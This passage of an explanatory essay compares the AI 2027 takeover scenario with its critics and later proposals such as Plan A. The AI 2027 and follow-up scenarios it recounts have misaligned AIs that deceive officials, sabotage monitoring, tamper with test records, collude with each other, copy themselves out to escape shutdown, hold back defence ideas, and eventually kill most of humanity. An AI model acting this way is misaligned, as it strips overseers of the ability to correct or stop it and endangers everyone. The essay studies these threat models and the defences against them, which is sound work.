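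The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can have their resources reviewed. In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives use much the same argument about the risk of moving too slowly to keep Agent-4 running in October 2027.

On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had restricted how the military could use its AI. Less than a day later, according to reports Sullivan cites, US forces used Anthropic's Claude when they began operations in Iran. Claude's exact role is unclear, but it probably advised or helped with planning, since nothing in Sullivan's account suggests that it ordered or launched an attack. Anthropic's restrictions were a refusal by the supplier rather than the government.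 AI 2027 has no such refusal because OpenBrain and the military want the same thing.

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is a clearer case of AI advising. Two systems, Lavender and Habsora, identified targets but did not carry out strikes. They helped the army go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Unless the number of people checking targets grew nearly as fast, each target must have got far less attention than before. Sullivan says outsiders can't determine how accurate the systems were.

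Neither is a documented case of AI acting alone. Governments have also been much more careful with civilian uses. Sullivan notes that none seems eager to let similar AI distribute civil benefits, where the government itself would bear the consequences of the AI's mistakes.

Military organisations can also be slow to adopt AI. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks the real contest with China is over whose organisational culture can adopt AI successfully, and he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare. He considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and wants "circuit breakers" instead.

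### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor. They all agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it so soon, because they think building it would take long experience of using AI in the real world.

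Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI 2027 team that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They write that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including datacentres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. In a footnote, the AI 2027 team adds that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, once developers have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor put more faith in ways of controlling AI other than alignment, but the AI 2027 team expects those to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

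The rule on critical systems would forbid much of what OpenBrain and the military do in 2028. It would do less to limit Agent-5's influence as an adviser, because officials still make the decisions, at least formally, and Agent-5 still asks permission. The broader advice to limit how much people trust AI covers this, but it is much harder to tell when an official has ignored it.

A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a new research agenda with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The paper charts views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. One corner contains the many AI company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. The opposite corner contains people who want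 to protect existing institutions from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. But they expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their first tests. They also want institutions to change. For example, if slow clinical trials are holding up new medicines, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

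This is a problem for the original argument, because slow institutions were part of what kept people in control, and making them faster removes some of that protection. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of other defences, above all resilience, which they call the most neglected. In government, resilience would require officials who can still do their jobs when the AI is switched off, which Agent-5's users would find very hard by early 2028.

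## From trusted adviser to takeover, and what might stop it

In *AI 2027*, most of the officials who could stop Agent-5 rely on its advice by early 2028. Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese company's AI, really understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it recognises the strategy as one it would follow itself.

### The deal between the AIs

Both AIs are misaligned, but they want somewhat different things. They still agree to support each other against the humans because they would rather share power than fight over it. The difficulty is making sure that neither cheats.

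AI 2027 describes one way the two AIs could enforce a compromise. They design a third AI whose goal is to carry it out, and each side then replaces its own AI with the new one. Cheating gets more dangerous as the replacement goes on. If one side breaks the agreement when the switch is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything its opponent has. A secret datacentre would help little, because most of the country's chips will soon run an AI that will look for it. Nobody can build such an AI today, because nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In the race ending, only the AIs have worked out how.

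By 2029 the US and China have built huge arsenals, including insect-sized drones that can kill soldiers before anyone notices them. Their AIs propose that both countries end the arms race and switch to Consensus-1, an AI whose supposed goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. To the public, this looks like a peace treaty. International monitors watch America replace Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips, and China goes through a similar procedure. The monitors can confirm which AI is running, but not what its goals are. Consensus-1 actually serves the two AIs that designed it and, through Agent-5, also serves Agent-4, whose interests Agent-5 exists to protect.

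For a while life gets much better. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and people whose work no longer matters receive a very generous income. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower humans, but people trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without an attack. It waits a long time because its success becomes more certain as it gains power. In early 2030, when its industrial zones are full, it gets permission to build in areas where people live. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining people are in its way, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

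### Permission first, force later

The killing comes two and a half years after December 2027, humanity's last plausible chance to stay in control. AI 2027 explains in a footnote why Agent-5 didn't risk a coup that month. People still had nuclear weapons and more physical power, so a failed coup might have stopped Agent-5 permanently, whereas it would lose almost nothing by settling space a few years later.

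In the race ending, the AI gains power by permission and uses force only after people have lost the ability to resist. Even if Consensus-1 had let everyone live, they would have had no way to overrule it. The permission depends on deception, because officials believe the AI follows the Spec and Agent-5 has sabotaged the monitoring that might have shown them otherwise. The threat of force also matters before the AI uses any, since by late 2029 it would be dangerous to refuse Consensus-1 anything, although hardly anyone considers refusing.

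December 2027 is a surprisingly early date for losing control, because in early 2028 Agent-5 still needs human workers to build its factories, and soldiers could presumably still cut the power to its datacentres. But the people who could give that order no longer want to. They lose the physical ability later, as the robots and weapons multiply. A scandal in spring 2028 as big as the October leak might therefore still have led to a shutdown, unless Agent-5 was good enough at managing officials to prevent it.

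### Could people defend themselves?

Many critics of the scenario doubt that AI will progress so quickly. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin sets that question aside and objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world capable of this could protect itself much better than today's world can.

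Buterin proposes defending against disease with cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut the spread of airborne diseases by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 together. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be just about enough to stop it. This assumes that the measures reach nearly everyone and that each works as well in combination as alone. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

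He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position. This fits the scenario, in which the AI prefers to wait until it is sure of success. But even if Consensus-1 never attacked, it would still run the economy and the armed forces, so deterrence could save lives without giving people back control.

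Buterin disagrees with the common view that attackers will always find a way into computer systems. He expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in critical software before they release it. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws. But the scenario has 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and he argues that if they can't write secure code, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. However, the copies might be able to write secure code and choose not to.

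To counter persuasion by a superintelligent AI, he proposes giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. These AIs would be only slightly less intelligent than the persuader and would help people analyse what it tells them. Since not everyone could have one in time, he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff. He also wants a less centralised internet, where no single AI could easily shape what everyone reads.

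Buterin sets three conditions for these defences to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

In the race ending, at least the last of these has failed by 2030, because Consensus-1 has captured both government and the media. People would have to build the defences, and keep them independent, while they were still suspicious enough of AI to want them.

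### Who would build the defences?

In his comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo replies that the same misaligned AIs would build the defences. In the race ending, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. The scenario doesn't spell this out, but Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies absorb their competitors or drive them out of business. Almost all new technology then comes from AIs that OpenBrain or DeepCent built, and those AIs can sabotage anything that threatens their plans. DeepCent might be able to build a rival analyst for officials, but its AI is misaligned too, and Americans would have no reason to trust it.

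Kokotajlo grants that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, more like a war than a single clean strike. AI 2027 keeps the story simple partly to save space. But he thinks humanity would still face a more skilled opponent in a stronger position. Even if France's power grid could withstand hacking, for instance, France would still have to defeat robot armies from the world's two largest economies.

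Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks people might notice the sabotage. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defence projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had left out an excellent idea that the experts included, the company would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replies that outside experts could name many reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and OpenAI isn't carrying out the best of them, but people don't agree that this proves bad intent. An AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defence projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

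Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, objects that OpenBrain has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo concedes that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5, but he expects the company's leaders to trust it. Davidson's test could work even with one dominant system, because it doesn't require a rival AI. But the company must be willing to run the test, and experts must be able to think of the missing idea themselves. That makes it more promising for Agent-3 than for Agent-5, which is far ahead of any expert.

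They also disagree about how much a delay matters. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could sabotage its defences or devise an attack it hadn't foreseen. Davidson replies that both a takeover and the physical defences against it take years, so a six-month delay seems acceptable. The scenario's dates partly support Davidson, since a company that matched Agent-5's December 2027 abilities by June 2028 would have two years before the attack. Agent-5 would keep improving during that time, but filters and sensors don't have to be as capable as the AI they protect against.

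Davidson's argument about delay and Buterin's argument about loyal analysts both depend on a second AI that is independent and aligned. In the scenario, DeepCent is only three months behind, and its AI joins the plot. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of each other. Even then, he doubts any of them would have an aligned AI, because making one would probably delay its developer by more than three months. The commenter abramdemski adds that even hundreds of companies might produce similar AIs, since they would use similar methods and data.

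Finnveden expects that if all the AIs were misaligned, they would overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with people and inform on the others. People could offer it a reward that the courts would enforce, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough, or could tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making deals and that humans might not, but says a credible offer would need only a few people.

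### Three companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two main changes to the original story. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 no longer accepts being shut down.

Competition makes the companies release powerful AIs sooner, so the public sees their faults sooner. NeuroMorph's AI removes a rarely used safety check from hospital software, and four intensive-care patients die. The company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which is mostly aligned. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Agent-4 tampers with its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down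 anyway because it judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned.

By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with China's misaligned AI. China later freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to servers around the world. It publishes itself online, tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. Many give it control of their drone and missile targeting, and it hacks the military systems of others. People still give it most of its power willingly, but now they are governments that know about the accusations and are more afraid of falling behind.

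In December 2027 Iran attacks an Elaris datacentre with drones. The US retaliates but avoids a wider war, which the misaligned AIs would have needed for a good chance of taking over. They had estimated their chance of success at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of space, and the US and its allies will get the rest. The AIs design a new Consensus-1 to enforce both this deal and a public arms-control treaty. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but the other AIs don't tell their own governments. Humanity survives and settles part of the galaxy under a US-led world government.

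As Finnveden expected, the misaligned AIs work together. They also bargain with humans, because an aligned AI with more computing power stands in their way. The better outcome depends partly on competition and partly on the story's assumptions that alignment is slightly easier than in the original and that the US government is more competent. The story's main author, Steven, is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. In a comment published with it, Kokotajlo calls the sequence of crises and a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the team's role-plays. He also admits a flaw in the original slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". Like Harms, he now thinks Agent-4 might try to escape.

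### Spreading defences and slowing down

Buterin wants to spread AI's abilities widely enough that no single system can get far ahead. He thinks a plan to build one dominant AI and keep it aligned could make people less safe, because nobody could stop that AI if it were misaligned. He therefore supports public AI projects and is wary of treating all openly available models as a danger. He would rather make people harder to harm than have a central power find and stop every threat. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI is dangerous, but he doesn't think protection is always enough. He points out that societies catch murderers because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible.

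Buterin also supports slowing down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no exemption for the military. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, which sets out a much more detailed slowdown called "Plan A". The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and in it the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones and move those to datacentres that the other government can inspect. The team estimates that a country would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI in secret with the remaining 1.5%. Companies keep developing AI, but only up to a limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about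 as capable as the best humans, and use those AIs under heavy guard to work on alignment.

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that companies should also publish how they train their AIs and let others catch up. This would largely answer Buterin's worry about concentrated power. Some of the economic growth in Plan A also pays for defensive technology. Its authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk that it would still end in total catastrophe.

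Plan A and the race ending both include a treaty between the US and China, but in Plan A people negotiate it before AI is too capable for them to contain. Around 2040, people still give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of everyday policy. Giving AIs that much authority would be safe only if the years of alignment research had worked and people could tell that it had.

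The treaty could also collapse before then. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the plan pauses software progress but keeps adding chips, an objection that Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) attributes to Davidson. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself five times faster, as Plan A estimates, a process that once took a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

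Plan A addresses this by having each country keep its datacentres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's. If the US cheated and China destroyed the American datacentres, China would lose its own in return, along with most of its economy. One fix Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AIs bomb the datacentres without human approval, but this would give AIs control of weapons before anyone had settled which AIs to trust. Forethought prefers to limit chips first and let software improve slowly, because adding datacentres later is easier than destroying them. It is still sympathetic to the plan overall.

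*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more basic complaint that the plan details how the two countries would monitor and threaten each other, but gives almost no detail on how they would make decisions together. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, would prefer to shut down advanced AI development altogether. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks that attempting Plan A might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

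Countries could start on Buterin's defences, such as better indoor air and more secure software, without waiting for a treaty. But installing them would take time, and both Buterin and Kokotajlo think the defences are more likely to work if superintelligence comes later.
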